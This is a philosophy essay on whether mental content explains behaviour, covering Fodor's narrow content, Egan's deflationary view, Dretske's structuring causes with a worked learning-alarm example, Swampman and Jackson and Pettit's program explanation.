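Fodor also accepted that nobody can say in English what a narrow content is, because English sentences have broad contents. Stich thought he could easily solve this problem by putting brackets round an ordinary sentence, so that a person believes [water is wet] if she, or any possible duplicate of her, believes that water is wet. But this gives the same narrow content to everyone's belief that water is wet, and Fodor's definition does not. An expert chemist and Oscar, who knows no chemistry, both believe that water is wet. Twin Oscar's matching belief is about XYZ, but the chemist's duplicate on Twin Earth has a concept tied explicitly to H2O, so his belief is still about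 H2O. The chemist's and Oscar's beliefs therefore have different functions.

The difference affects Stich's main objection, that narrow content is too coarse. If a mind is a machine driven by syntax, the laws that govern it will distinguish Keller's belief about the cat from Stich's, whereas the bracketed content is the same for both. Kenneth Taylor replied that, on Fodor's official definition, the two beliefs might have different narrow contents, because their broad contents might differ in some contexts. Stich answered that the same would then probably be true of many people who differ less than he and Keller do, until only duplicates shared narrow contents. That would leave psychologists with hardly any generalisations to make. Fodor needed the function to sort beliefs neither too coarsely nor too finely, and Stich was right that Fodor had given no argument that it would.

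### A coin's narrow value

Even if Fodor could define the function, it might not explain behaviour. Suppose someone defines the *narrow value* of a disc as a function from its origin to what it is worth. A disc with the weight and width of a quarter is worth 25 cents if it came from the mint and nothing if it came from anywhere else. A button is worth nothing wherever it came from. A real quarter and a good counterfeit therefore have the same narrow value, and we could use a disc's narrow value to predict whether the vending machine would accept it. Yet it would be odd to say that the machine accepts a disc because of its narrow value. It accepts the disc because of its weight and width, which the narrow value describes only indirectly, by what such a disc would be worth given different origins.

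If the government withdrew quarters from circulation tomorrow, even discs from the mint would be worth nothing. Their narrow value would have changed, but the machine would still accept them. One could avoid this result by counting the law, along with the disc's origin, as part of the context. But a law could give any value to a disc of any shape, so the function would have to list what each shape would be worth under every possible law, and it would contain no information about the disc beyond its shape.

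A similar problem arises for thoughts. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker asked what must stay the same when we imagine Oscar's belief in other contexts. They raised the question about a relative of Fodor's proposal, but it applies to his as well. If only the inner symbol must stay the same, the contexts will include some in which that symbol means that dogs have fur. If the belief's broad content must stay the same, the contexts will exclude Twin Oscar's. If its narrow content must stay the same, we must already know the narrow content we are trying to work out.

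Fodor could reply that the coin comparison is unfair in one respect. We can measure a disc and state its width, but nobody can yet describe the brain state that makes Oscar reach for the glass, so we may have to pick it out by what it would be about in various places. Narrow content would then be useful as a label, but the labelled state, not the function, would still be what moved his arm. Other critics object that the internal states philosophers substitute for a broad content form a gerrymandered class. By the mid-1990s Fodor had given up the view that narrow content is important for psychology.

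### Egan's theory and its gloss

Egan agrees with Fodor that computational processes do not respond to content. But in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), Egan argues that Fodor needed narrow content only because he thought that computational states have their contents *essentially*, meaning that a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. If their contents are not essential, duplicates can share computational states without sharing any content. Psychologists can then attribute broad contents, which Egan thinks serve them better because they usually want to know how an animal copes with its normal surroundings.

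On her view a computational theory explains mainly by specifying a mathematical function. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) uses a model of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. To plan a movement, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target:

$$X_{\text{target}} - X_{\text{hand}} = X_{\text{difference}}$$

If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (40, 60), in centimetres, the hand has to move by the difference, (30, 40). A mariner who knows the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction, in kilometres. Egan's other example is a filter in David Marr's theory of early vision that smooths an image and finds where the light intensity changes sharply. The filter would compute the same mathematical function in an environment where light behaved differently, or as part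 of a system for hearing.

A function that applies equally to hands and ships can't by itself explain how anyone picks up a cup. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, what Egan calls the *theory proper* therefore also includes the algorithms, structures and processes that compute the function, and general facts about the normal environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in light intensity often occur at the edges of objects. She holds that this is enough to explain why the animal can see. Saying that one of the structures *represents* an edge adds a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with the question that prompted it.

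Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, extends this view from science to everyday explanations of behaviour. People always attribute content for some practical purpose. A gloss can help researchers keep track of a complicated process or stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet. It also lets them speak of mistakes. When a shadow in poor light produces the state that normally goes with an edge, we say the visual system has misrepresented the shadow, although the filter has done the same calculation as usual.

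The content assigned to a state varies with the researcher's purpose. A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. A biologist studying the frog's place in its ecosystem might say that its visual state represents a fly, while one studying how its eyes work might say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks no further fact determines which of them is right. She rejects Dretske's demand that content play a causal role because, she says, content "doesn't causally explain anything".

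She also has her own Twin Earth case, about a visual mechanism called Visua whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate correlate with shadows, and this helps its owner to see where things are. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the theorist writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. The mathematics is correct on both planets, but sales fall on Earth because readers there want to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to explain it.

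Egan's position is milder than Stich's. Her theory proper includes facts about the environment, such as edges and light, and it can explain the success of Visua and its twin by different local facts. She denies that any of these facts gives a state its content. A commenter on the *Brains Blog* asked her how she decides which facts about the environment belong in the theory, since the frog's state correlates with many things and only someone with an explanatory aim can choose among them. Egan answered that researchers begin with a capacity described in terms of content, but that their explanation of it need not use those terms. She also granted that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. If so, our interests influence both the theory and the gloss, and their influence cannot distinguish the two.

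Egan treats vehicles as real physical structures. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies challenge the distinction by arguing that neuroscientists cannot identify the vehicles without assigning them contents. Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that theorists want a theory to hold even in environments where the gloss that helped them construct it would not apply. This answer is reasonable if content is only a means of finding the vehicles, since people often discover a thing under a description they later drop. It is less convincing if content is our only way to tell which parts of the brain's activity make up one vehicle. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a similar doubt about whether a device's physical workings determine which function it computes.

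### Shape and appearance in face cells

Egan sets two conditions for content to belong in the theory proper. First, scientists must sort states partly by their content, so that a change of content would be a change in the system itself. Second, something other than the scientists' convenience must determine what the content is. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that a study of monkeys' brains meets them.

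Le Chang and Doris Tsao published the study in 2017. They marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 human faces and calculated the 25 dimensions along which the arrangement of the landmarks varied most. The first of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They called these dimensions "shape", and used 25 more for "appearance", which covers such things as the texture and hue of the skin. A list of 50 numbers could then describe any face. Chang and Tsao generated faces by choosing the numbers at random, showed them to macaques, and recorded how strongly individual cells fired. They found that a cell's response r was close to a *dot product*, which multiplies each number in the face's list f by a weight in the cell's own list a and adds up the results:

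$$r = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_{50} f_{50}$$

Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. One region had mostly shape cells and another mostly appearance cells, though each had some of both. The researchers could reconstruct the faces with high accuracy from the activity of about 200 cells.

Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguished the two types of cell by their content, meaning what the cells encode, rather than by their mathematics or location, since both types compute a dot product and their regions overlap.

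However, two dot products with different weights are, by the usual definition, different functions. Take a simplified face with one number for shape and one for appearance, (3, 1). A cell with weights (1, 0) responds with 3, and a cell with weights (0, 1) responds with 1. Egan can therefore reply that the cells do differ mathematically. Heemskerk foresees this reply and answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until we know what they are weights *for*, and that without knowing this we have not explained how the monkey recognises faces. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes correlations between cells and surroundings. Heemskerk objects that there are far too many such correlations. Because faces occur with hands, for example, the cells also correlate with hands, which play no part in recognising a face.

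To show that a change of content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat but each begins to emit its own sound, and that the shape cells come to carry information about these sounds. The animal then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a new way, so the system has changed in both cases. But the cells would need a new connection to the ears, so the animal would no longer be a duplicate of its earlier self. Visua and its twin are internally identical and differ only in what their states correlate with, and the example does not show whether a difference of that sort would matter. Heemskerk also says that the mathematical function would have to change if sounds determined the cell's weights. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that shape cells and appearance cells compute the same function despite their different weights.

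Heemskerk has a better answer to Egan's second condition. He proposes that a state's content is limited to what the system can take in and what later stages of processing can *decode*, or recover, from the state. In a simplified version of one of his examples, a neuron fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times when it sees blue. A scientist recording from the neuron can tell the colours apart, but if every neuron further along treats any rate above 50 as 50, the animal cannot use the difference, so the difference is not part of the content. The limit comes from the animal's brain, not from the scientist's interests. Chang and Tsao showed mainly what researchers could decode, and Heemskerk says that their hypothesis that the brain decodes the same information needs more testing. He also concedes that "face" is only a gloss in their study, because they gave a technical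 definition of shape but not of a face.

The decoding limit makes it doubtful, though, that the content Heemskerk defends is the kind that differs between duplicates. Oscar's brain cannot distinguish H2O from XYZ using the signals that reach it, and Visua cannot distinguish an edge on Earth from a shadow on Twin Earth that produces the same signals. If a state's content includes only differences that the system can decode, duplicates will often have the same content even where their surroundings differ. Heemskerk's argument may therefore justify using content in neuroscience without justifying any appeal to the difference between Oscar's thoughts and Twin Oscar's.

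## Content as the reason a causal link was formed

Stich, Fodor and Egan each looked for something other than broad content to explain how an inner state produces a movement. Fred Dretske was willing to leave that task to neuroscience. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he accepted that a belief sets off a person's movements solely because of its intrinsic make-up. But he also asked why that inner state leads to that movement rather than another, and argued that the answer depends on what the state is about.

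### Two questions about a garage door

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat connected to the motor of a garage door. When the day gets warmer, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which sends current to the motor and opens the door. The heat is the *triggering cause* of the door's opening. The *structuring cause* is whatever led to the thermostat being connected to the garage door instead of the furnace, and it explains why a warm thermostat now causes the door to open. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the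 movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming are the reason it has that effect.

Structuring causes are ordinary causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that they produce a standing condition, such as a wire being in place, without which the trigger would not have had its effect. Attaching the wire was a triggering cause of the wire being there and a structuring cause of the door opening months later.

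Dretske combined this distinction with a view about what behaviour is. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves but she hasn't moved it. For her to move it, something inside her must cause the movement. Dretske concluded that a piece of behaviour is the whole process of an internal state C causing a movement M, rather than M alone. So when we ask why Bonnie raised her arm, we are asking why C caused M. As with the garage door, we may want to know what triggered C or why C is connected to M.

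### Indication and recruitment

The curve of a thermostat's metal strip depends on the temperature, which is why engineers connect such strips to furnaces. What the strip *indicates* thus helps to explain the wiring, but it does so through the engineers' beliefs, and beliefs are what Dretske was trying to explain. He needed a case in which an indicator comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, without anyone having to know what it indicates. He thought ordinary learning provides such cases.

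Indication is the relation between a natural sign and what it is a sign of. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year and, in a dry region, that the year was wet. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation. According to Ludwig, Dretske made clear in reply to critics that he meant a stricter relation, in which the thing indicated has a probability of 1 given the sign and certain fixed background conditions. A sign in this strict sense can't be wrong, so Dretske needed a further step to get from signs to beliefs, which can be.

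Suppose a rat is in a cage where pressing a lever brings food, but only while a light is on. Some state C of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. At first C does not cause the rat to press the lever. The rat occasionally presses it by accident, and food arrives if the light is on. Gradually C comes to cause pressing. Many other states in the rat's brain could have come to cause pressing, but C did because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske called this *recruitment*. Once learning has recruited C for this reason, C has the function of indicating that the light is on, and in Dretske's view it thereby *represents* that the light is on. Things can fail to perform their functions, so C can now misrepresent. For example, if a disturbance in the brain produces C while the light is off, the rat will press the lever and get no food.

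Dretske regarded C as a simple belief. He also held that a basic desire for food is the rat's tendency to form such links when a movement leads to food.

Lockery and Stich compared this sketch with what neuroscientists had found in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the gill came to respond more strongly to that neuron, but not to another whose activity they had not paired with the shock. Further work located the change in the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. The connection had existed all along and only became stronger, but Lockery and Stich think this is enough for Dretske, because the fact that the first neuron's activity went with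 the shock explains why its connection became stronger and the other neuron's didn't.

### A detector with one weight

The account is easier to assess in a case we can calculate. In *supervised learning*, a system adjusts itself to fit examples labelled with the right answer. A flood alarm in a cellar could learn this way. A sensor on the floor gives a signal x, which is +1 if it detects liquid and −1 if not. During training, a float gauge supplies the label y, which is +1 if the cellar is flooded and −1 if not. The alarm has one adjustable number, the weight w, and its prediction of y is wx.

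Training looks for the weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible. If E stands for an average over the examples, then since x² and y² always equal 1,

$$E[(y - wx)^2] = 1 - 2w\,E[xy] + w^2$$

This is smallest when w = E[xy]. The product xy is +1 when signal and label agree and −1 when they disagree, so if they agree in a proportion p of the examples,

$$w = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

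If they agree 90% of the time, w is 0.8. If they agree half the time, w is 0 and the signal has no effect on the prediction.

The alarm can reach this weight without storing the examples or calculating p. After each example it changes w a little:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x = w + \eta\,(xy - w)$$

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. If η is 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, w always equals the average of xy over the examples so far. Everything this rule uses is present in the alarm at the time of the update, so it fits the transition rule that makes content seem to play no role. The correlation between x and y is a fact about many examples, so it is not present at any one update, but it explains why w ends up at 0.8 and not at 0.

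Suppose the alarm sounds whenever wx is above 0.5. If it goes off tonight, the triggering cause is the sensor's reading. The reason why such a reading sets it off at all is that similar readings went with floods during training. An engineer who examined the alarm could measure the weight without learning how it came to have that value. (A sensor that is right 90% of the time doesn't strictly indicate anything by Dretske's definition. But certainty has no special place in the learning rule, which gives a weight of 0.98 for 99% agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so a notion of indication that comes in degrees would fit this kind of learning better.)

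An identical alarm could sit in a cellar on Twin Earth, where cellars flood with XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ affects the sensor and lifts the float just as H2O does, so x and y take the same values in the same order. Every update is therefore the same, and w is again 0.8. If the sensor's state represents H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, that difference in content has not affected the wiring.

Dretske could reply that water caused the readings that shaped the alarm on Earth, even though XYZ would have had the same effect. Similarly, if a dog bite and a scratch from a nail left two men with identical scars, the dog would still explain the first man's scar. This is correct, but the dispute is about which *properties* of the causes are relevant. Water shaped the alarm because it set off the sensor and lifted the float, and XYZ does both. Dretske's account gives a role to the fact that the sensor's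 state coincided with floods, but not to the fact that the floods were of H2O in particular.

### What the bird learned about butterflies

Perhaps, then, the alarm on Earth represents only that there is a flood of some liquid. Dretske needs a way to decide what a state represents, because any state that indicates one thing also indicates many others. Lockery and Stich develop this objection using one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a substance from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but do not store it. A bird that has eaten several monarchs will avoid both species. The state C that makes it avoid them correlates with foul-tasting monarchs, with monarchs in general (a few of which are harmless), and with monarchs and viceroys taken together.

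Dretske answered that C represents whichever of these conditions explains its recruitment. Lockery and Stich take this to mean the foul-tasting monarchs, since only they punished the bird. But then, if a rat gets food only some of the times it presses the lever in the light, its C should represent only the flashes that went with food. Lockery and Stich think the rat has clearly learned about the light in general. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why it keeps pressing when no food comes, and it can't tell the two sorts of flash apart. If C instead represents everything the animal can't tell apart, the bird's C represents monarchs and viceroys alike, so the bird is never mistaken about a viceroy. More generally, C would represent whatever triggers it, and misrepresentation would be impossible.

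In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, but its failures suggest how to build a better theory.

This difficulty is a particular problem for anyone hoping to use Dretske's account to defend broad content. If a state's content includes only the differences that affected learning, the alarms on Earth and Twin Earth have the same content. If the content is more specific than that, the extra detail did not help to form the link. Broad content could still differ between duplicates whose states correlated with different things in training, such as a flood for one and a gas leak for the other. But a theory that makes content specific enough to distinguish H2O from XYZ must get that detail from somewhere else.

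### Learning as a local process

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that a brain's states seem to respond only to one another's local, intrinsic features, even during learning. If those features screen off what happens outside the brain, the original problem has only moved from the time of action to the time of learning.

The flood alarm shows how this could happen. Its labels come from a gauge, and the gauge can break.

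| Gauge | Signal agrees with floods | Signal agrees with labels | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| working perfectly | 90% | 90% | 0.8 |
| broken, gives random labels | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| replaced by a prankster who copies the signal nine times in ten | 50% | 90% | 0.8 |

The weight depends on agreement with the labels, regardless of the actual floods. The labels therefore screen off the floods, much as a coin's shape screens off its origin.

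The encyclopedia suggests that Dretske might answer with a counterfactual: if the gauge had been working but its signal had not correlated with floods, the weight would have been close to 0. This is true, but the coin's origin passes a similar test, so the reply depends on whether a counterfactual theory of causal relevance is sound.

Dretske can also reply that a working gauge gives the label it does because of the flood, so the flood and its label are not competing causes. A burning fuse screens off the match from the explosion, but the match is still a cause of the explosion. Likewise, the floods are among the causes of the weight, even though they acted through the gauge. But the mint is also among the causes of a vending machine's accepting a quarter, because it stamped the coin into the shape that the machine accepts. The reply therefore makes the outside world part of the explanation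 of the wiring, but it gives content no better explanatory standing than the origin of a coin.

Ludwig adds, citing Jaegwon Kim, that neuroscientists can explain how a link formed just as well as they can explain what triggered a movement. If a complete neural explanation leaves no room for reasons, asking about structuring causes won't make room for them, so the exclusion problem remains. Ludwig reports that Dretske later agreed that he had not clearly separated this problem from the problem of content that is not intrinsic to the brain, and that he should have directed his account mainly at the problem of content. The exclusion problem would therefore need a separate solution, but Dretske may still have solved the problem about content.

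### Whether content came too late

Even if what C indicated helped to form the link, C's *content* may not have. On Dretske's account, only once learning has recruited C does it have the function of indicating the light, and so represent it. Ludwig objects that representing the light therefore can't be why C came to cause pressing, since C was recruited because it *indicated* the light, before it represented anything.

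When Ludwig presented this objection at a conference in 1991, Dretske replied that content is relevant to explanation because it *points* to the earlier facts that were the actual causes. Ludwig thinks this implausible and asks why we don't simply mention those facts instead. One reason might be that we often know what people believe but seldom know how they learned it. We do sometimes explain things this way. For example, "it's a duelling scar" is a good explanation of a mark on a man's cheek, although a sword caused the mark, and its being a duelling scar did not. But if content is only a pointer, then, as Ludwig notes, reasons are not causally relevant to behaviour, and he thinks Dretske's aim was to show how they can be.

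Ludwig also has a more formal argument. If we replace "C represents the light" with Dretske's definition of it, the statement "C causes M because C represents the light" becomes, roughly:

*C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated the light).*

Ludwig assumes that whatever explains why C causes M also explains why C causes some movement. The fact in brackets should then explain why C causes some movement, but it is the fact that something else, C's having indicated the light, explains this. Ludwig concludes that Dretske has confused what explains the link with the fact that it explains it. If Dretske simplified the definition, so that C represents whatever it has indicated in the past, content would be the right kind of thing to explain the link. But nearly everything that has existed for any length of time has indicated something, so nearly everything would have content.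 One could question Ludwig's assumption, but the objection about timing doesn't rely on it.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, take this criticism further and conclude that Dretske's view is untenable. They first argue that for facts about meaning to be structuring causes, Dretske must distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive. They then argue that facts about the information a state carries, which are only one ingredient of Dretske's facts about meaning, would explain the link better. Finally, they reject these too in favour of facts of *co-instantiation*, roughly, that the state and the condition in fact occurred together.

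The flood alarm supports the last step of Hofmann and Schulte's argument. When the step sizes make w a running average, ten examples in which signal and label agree nine times give a weight of exactly 0.8, whether the sensor is reliable or was just lucky. If a reliable sensor agrees with the label in only five of the ten, the weight is 0. A reliable sensor is likely to agree with the label often, but the weight depends on how often it actually did. These co-occurrences are still facts about the alarm's history, not its present make-up, and some of them involve floods, so the argument does not make the environment irrelevant to the wiring. It does suggest that we can explain the wiring without saying that anything represented a flood.

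### Explaining what happens now

In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Lilian raises her hand in class because she wants the teacher's attention and believes this is how to get it. The learning that connected her belief to the movement of her arm ended long before. We normally suppose that what she believes matters to what she is doing now, not only to what happened when she learned how classrooms work.

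Dretske can answer that the explanation of a present event may lie in the past. The garage door opened today because somebody wired it up last year. Lockery and Stich agree that we need this kind of explanation for animals. Suppose one hungry bird avoids a viceroy butterfly and another of the same species eats one. A description of the birds' circuits explains how each reacted, but to understand why the circuits differ, we have to know what each bird ate before. But Lockery and Stich doubt that such explanations need anything as rich as belief or misrepresentation.

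Ludwig thinks the appeal to history is implausible in the case of people. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he was doing by his reasons, without worrying that he had never learned anything.

If learning continues, though, the correlation also explains why the link persists. In the flood alarm, the average change in w at each update is η(E[xy] − w). When signal and label agree 90% of the time and w is 0.8, this is zero. But if they began to agree only half the time, the average weight would drift downwards, and with η fixed at 0.01 it would fall to about 0.29 after a hundred more examples. So the continuing correlation keeps the weight at 0.8. The same could be true of Lilian if her belief would stop causing her to raise her arm once teachers stopped responding to raised hands. The correlation does not sustain the link in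 a system whose wiring no longer changes, because the system's present weights determine what it does whether or not the correlation still holds.

Beliefs also have too many effects for the rat to be a good model of them. Ludwig's example is the belief that you have insulted me. If I am timid, I may do nothing, and if I am easily angered, I may insult you back, hit you or start planning your public embarrassment. If learning recruited this belief to cause one of these reactions, its content would not explain any of the others, including one I have never tried. Dretske could say that learning recruits a belief for a more general role, in which its effects depend on what else the person believes and wants. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement can't be the model for this and that it isn't clear what could be.

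That is less mysterious in an artificial neural network, where one internal state can feed into many later ones and training can adjust all these connections according to the errors they help to produce. The state acquires its role in combination with others, and it may have effects in combinations that never occurred in training. But each adjustment uses only values inside the system, which leaves Ludwig's further worry that it is hard to see how the process could be sensitive to the particular distant things a belief is about.

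### Systems without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, now known as *Swampman*. Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but no learning or evolution has shaped him. If content comes from such a history, his states have no content, and we can't cite his beliefs to explain why he reaches for a glass of water. An alarm whose weight happens to be 0.8 because of a manufacturing fault is a similar case. It goes off in the same circumstances as the trained alarm, but no past correlation with floods explains why it does.

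Some defenders of historical theories accept this result. They say their theories describe what content turns out to be in the actual world, not what we would call content in strange cases, so if the theory and the intuition conflict, we should doubt the intuition. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* argues that both sides are partly right. It accepts that content requires real causal connections with the world, but also that it is appealing to think Swampman's states have content.

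This reply can defend a theory of what content is. It is less useful for deciding whether content explains behaviour, since Swampman does everything the original would do, and whatever explains his movements is also present in the original. Dretske could accept this too, because on his view content explains why the original has the wiring that produces those movements, whereas Swampman has his wiring because of an extraordinary accident.

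Nicholas Shea has proposed a less severe view, described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026). On Shea's view, Swampman has no settled content at first, but he can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The faulty alarm could acquire content in a similar way. If somebody connected it to a gauge and let it keep learning, its weight might stay near 0.8, but it would now stay there because the signal agreed with the labels.

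Landau and Keren point out that this matters for large language models, which did not evolve. A theory that bases content on evolution alone will have trouble with them, but one that lets learning supply the history can at least treat training as a possible source of content for their internal features. Unlike rats, trained systems can also be copied, which raises the question of whether a correlation in one system's history can explain what its copies do. If an engineer copies a trained alarm's weight into a thousand new alarms, none of the new alarms has been near a flood, but each has a weight of 0.8 because the first alarm's signal agreed with its labels. By Dretske's standard, that correlation is a structuring cause of what all the alarms do, even though it belongs to the history of only the first.

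## Program explanation: relevance without efficacy

Dretske appeals to the past to explain why Lilian raises her hand in class. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for her present belief to explain it, even if the content of that belief does nothing to produce the movement. They set out the proposal in *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988) and generalised it in *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990). On their account, a property can belong in a causal explanation because its presence ensures the presence of another property that produces the effect.

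### Four assumptions that conflict

The 1990 paper begins with three assumptions. One is that a causal explanation must direct us to a property that is causally relevant to the effect. Another is that there are good causal explanations at many levels, including those of biology, psychology and everyday life. The third is a test for when a property F is *not* efficacious in producing an effect. F fails if there is a different property G that meets all of these conditions:

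1. F is efficacious in producing the effect only if G is.
2. F's presence does not help to produce G's presence, as an earlier link in a causal chain helps to produce a later one.
3. F does not combine with G to produce the effect.

By itself, the first condition would imply that a match that sets off an explosion by lighting a fuse has no efficacy, so the second makes an exception for causal chains. If two people push a car that is too heavy for either of them, each push moves the car only if the other does, so without the third condition we would have to conclude that neither push does anything.

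Now take the fragility of a glass that breaks when someone drops it. Fragility is efficacious only if the bonds between the glass's molecules are. It did not produce those bonds, and it isn't an extra force that joins them in breaking the glass. So fragility is not efficacious. The same reasoning applies to almost every property outside basic physics, since some arrangement of physical properties underlies each of them. (If physics has no lowest level, the test may leave nothing efficacious at all.)

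Jackson and Pettit reject a fourth assumption that many people would add, that only efficacious properties are causally relevant. They reject it because, together with the other three, it implies that psychology and biology offer no causal explanations, which contradicts the assumption that they do. This is also their answer to the exclusion problem. Segal (2009) notes in *The causal inefficacy of content* that this problem leads some philosophers to consider whether psychological properties are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they cause nothing. Jackson and Pettit accept that psychological properties produce nothing, but they deny that this makes them irrelevant.

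### The glass, the peg and the flask

They call a property like fragility a *programming* property, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although only the machine's circuits cause them. An explanation that cites such a property is a *program explanation*, and one that cites the efficacious properties is a *process explanation*.

The glass breaks because of its particular molecular structure. Its fragility ensures that it has some structure or other that will give way when it hits the floor. This is nearly true by definition, since calling a glass fragile means that it has such a structure.

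Suppose a peg has a square end with sides of 5 cm, and someone tries to push it through a round hole 5 cm across. Contact between particular bits of wood at its corners and particular bits of the board stops it. Turning the peg brings different bits into contact, but it still won't go through. The end of the peg has an area of 25 square centimetres and the hole about 19.6, so at least about 5.4 square centimetres of the peg must overlap the board, however it is turned. The peg's squareness, together with the size of the hole, ensures that some part of the peg will push against the board, although the squareness itself doesn't push against anything.

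In the third case, someone boils water in a closed flask and the flask cracks. The process explanation is that certain molecules struck a certain part of the glass hard enough to break the bonds there. The program explanation is that the water was at boiling point. Temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules, so it does not settle which molecule will strike where, but it makes it overwhelmingly likely that some molecule will break a bond. If there are n independent collisions and each has a probability q of breaking one, the probability that at least one does so is

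$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each collision has a one-in-a-billion chance of cracking the flask and that there are ten billion collisions. The probability that the flask cracks is then about 0.99995. So a programming property need not make its effect certain. It also programs for the effect only under a fairly general description. For example, the temperature of the water explains why the flask cracked, but not why the crack runs to the left.

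Program explanations contain information that process explanations leave out. If we know the temperature, we can see that if the molecule that broke the flask had missed, another would have broken it soon afterwards. Someone who knew only the path of that molecule might suppose that the flask had been unlucky.

### What a belief about water programs for

Jackson and Pettit are functionalists. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its role in leading from perception and other mental states to action, and that many different physical states could play the same role. *Functionalism and Broad Content* discusses what this theory should say about beliefs with broad contents, which depend partly on things outside the believer. In a review of *Mind, Morality, and Explanation*, a collection of Jackson and Pettit's papers, some written with Michael Smith, Schroeder (2004) presents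 program explanation as their answer to the worry that broad contents explain nothing.

Suppose Oscar is thirsty and believes there is water in the glass in front of him. His belief ensures that he has some brain state that, given his thirst, will move his arm towards the glass. If a few neurons had fired differently but he had still held the belief, his arm would still have moved. So his belief seems to program for the movement much as the water's temperature programs for the crack.

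Programming, as the examples present it, requires only that Oscar's belief guarantee some suitable brain state. It does not require the brain state to guarantee the belief, as Shoemaker's reply to the exclusion problem does. Schroeder, however, describes programming as a relation in which the higher property is present *in virtue of* the lower one. This is true of the glass, whose structure makes it fragile, but only partly true of Oscar, whose belief is about water partly because of where he has lived.

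Twin Oscar's belief is about XYZ, and it programs for the same movement. To see why, let N be the property of having one of the brain states that would move a thirsty person's arm in this way, and let E be whatever facts about surroundings and history make Oscar's belief about water. If his belief consists of both together, then

$$\text{belief about water} = N \text{ and } E$$

N alone ensures that some efficacious brain state is present. Twin Oscar has N in different surroundings, and his arm moves just as far. E without N does not ensure that such a state is present, because many people have lived around water all their lives and are not reaching for a glass. The belief as a whole programs for the movement only because N does. Similarly, being a square peg carved in Norway ensures that a peg will not go through the hole, but having been carved in Norway contributes nothing to this.

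Jackson and Pettit could object to the division into N and E. Oscar, Helen Keller and an expert chemist might all believe that there is water in the glass, yet their brain states might have nothing in common that a neuroscientist could recognise. Perhaps all that unites these states is that they are beliefs about water. Without E, what remains is a long list of brain states, which nobody would cite as a property in an explanation. *Causal Depth, Theoretical Appropriateness, and Individualism in Psychology*, a 1994 paper by Robert Wilson, would support them up to a point, since it argues that broad explanations in psychology sometimes have more explanatory power than those restricted to what is inside the person.

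This is a good reason for psychologists to go on talking about water. But every brain state on the list would move the arm the same way if its owner had grown up on Twin Earth. We need to know something about the environment to write the list, but a state's being on the list ensures the movement in either environment.

Jackson and Pettit could also point out that Twin Earth is not a realistic possibility for anyone. If programming requires only that a property ensure the effect across the circumstances that might realistically have arisen, then believing that there is water in the glass does this just as well as believing that there is water *or something just like it* in the glass. That seems right, and it means that broad content is no worse than narrow content for explaining what people do on Earth. Their later paper *Some Content is Narrow* is consistent with this. Although it defends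 narrow content, it notes that it is notoriously hard to show that only narrow content can play the causal explanatory role that a scientific psychology requires. But one property can be no worse than another merely because the difference between them doesn't affect the outcome. In practice, a coin's origin predicts what a vending machine will do about as well as its shape does, even though the machine doesn't detect origin.

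I think their best reply concerns movements that take time. Suppose Oscar has a belief about the particular glass he is looking at, and someone slides it ten centimetres to the left as he reaches. His hand follows it. Now imagine a duplicate of Oscar who is looking at a perfect but motionless projected image of a glass. The two men's arms set off in the same way, but only Oscar's changes course. His belief is about that glass partly because light from it is reaching his eyes, and the same connection will supply his next inputs. Both men are in the same state $s_t$ but receive different later inputs $x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots$. So the part of the content outside Oscar's head ensures something about the path of his hand that his present brain state does not.

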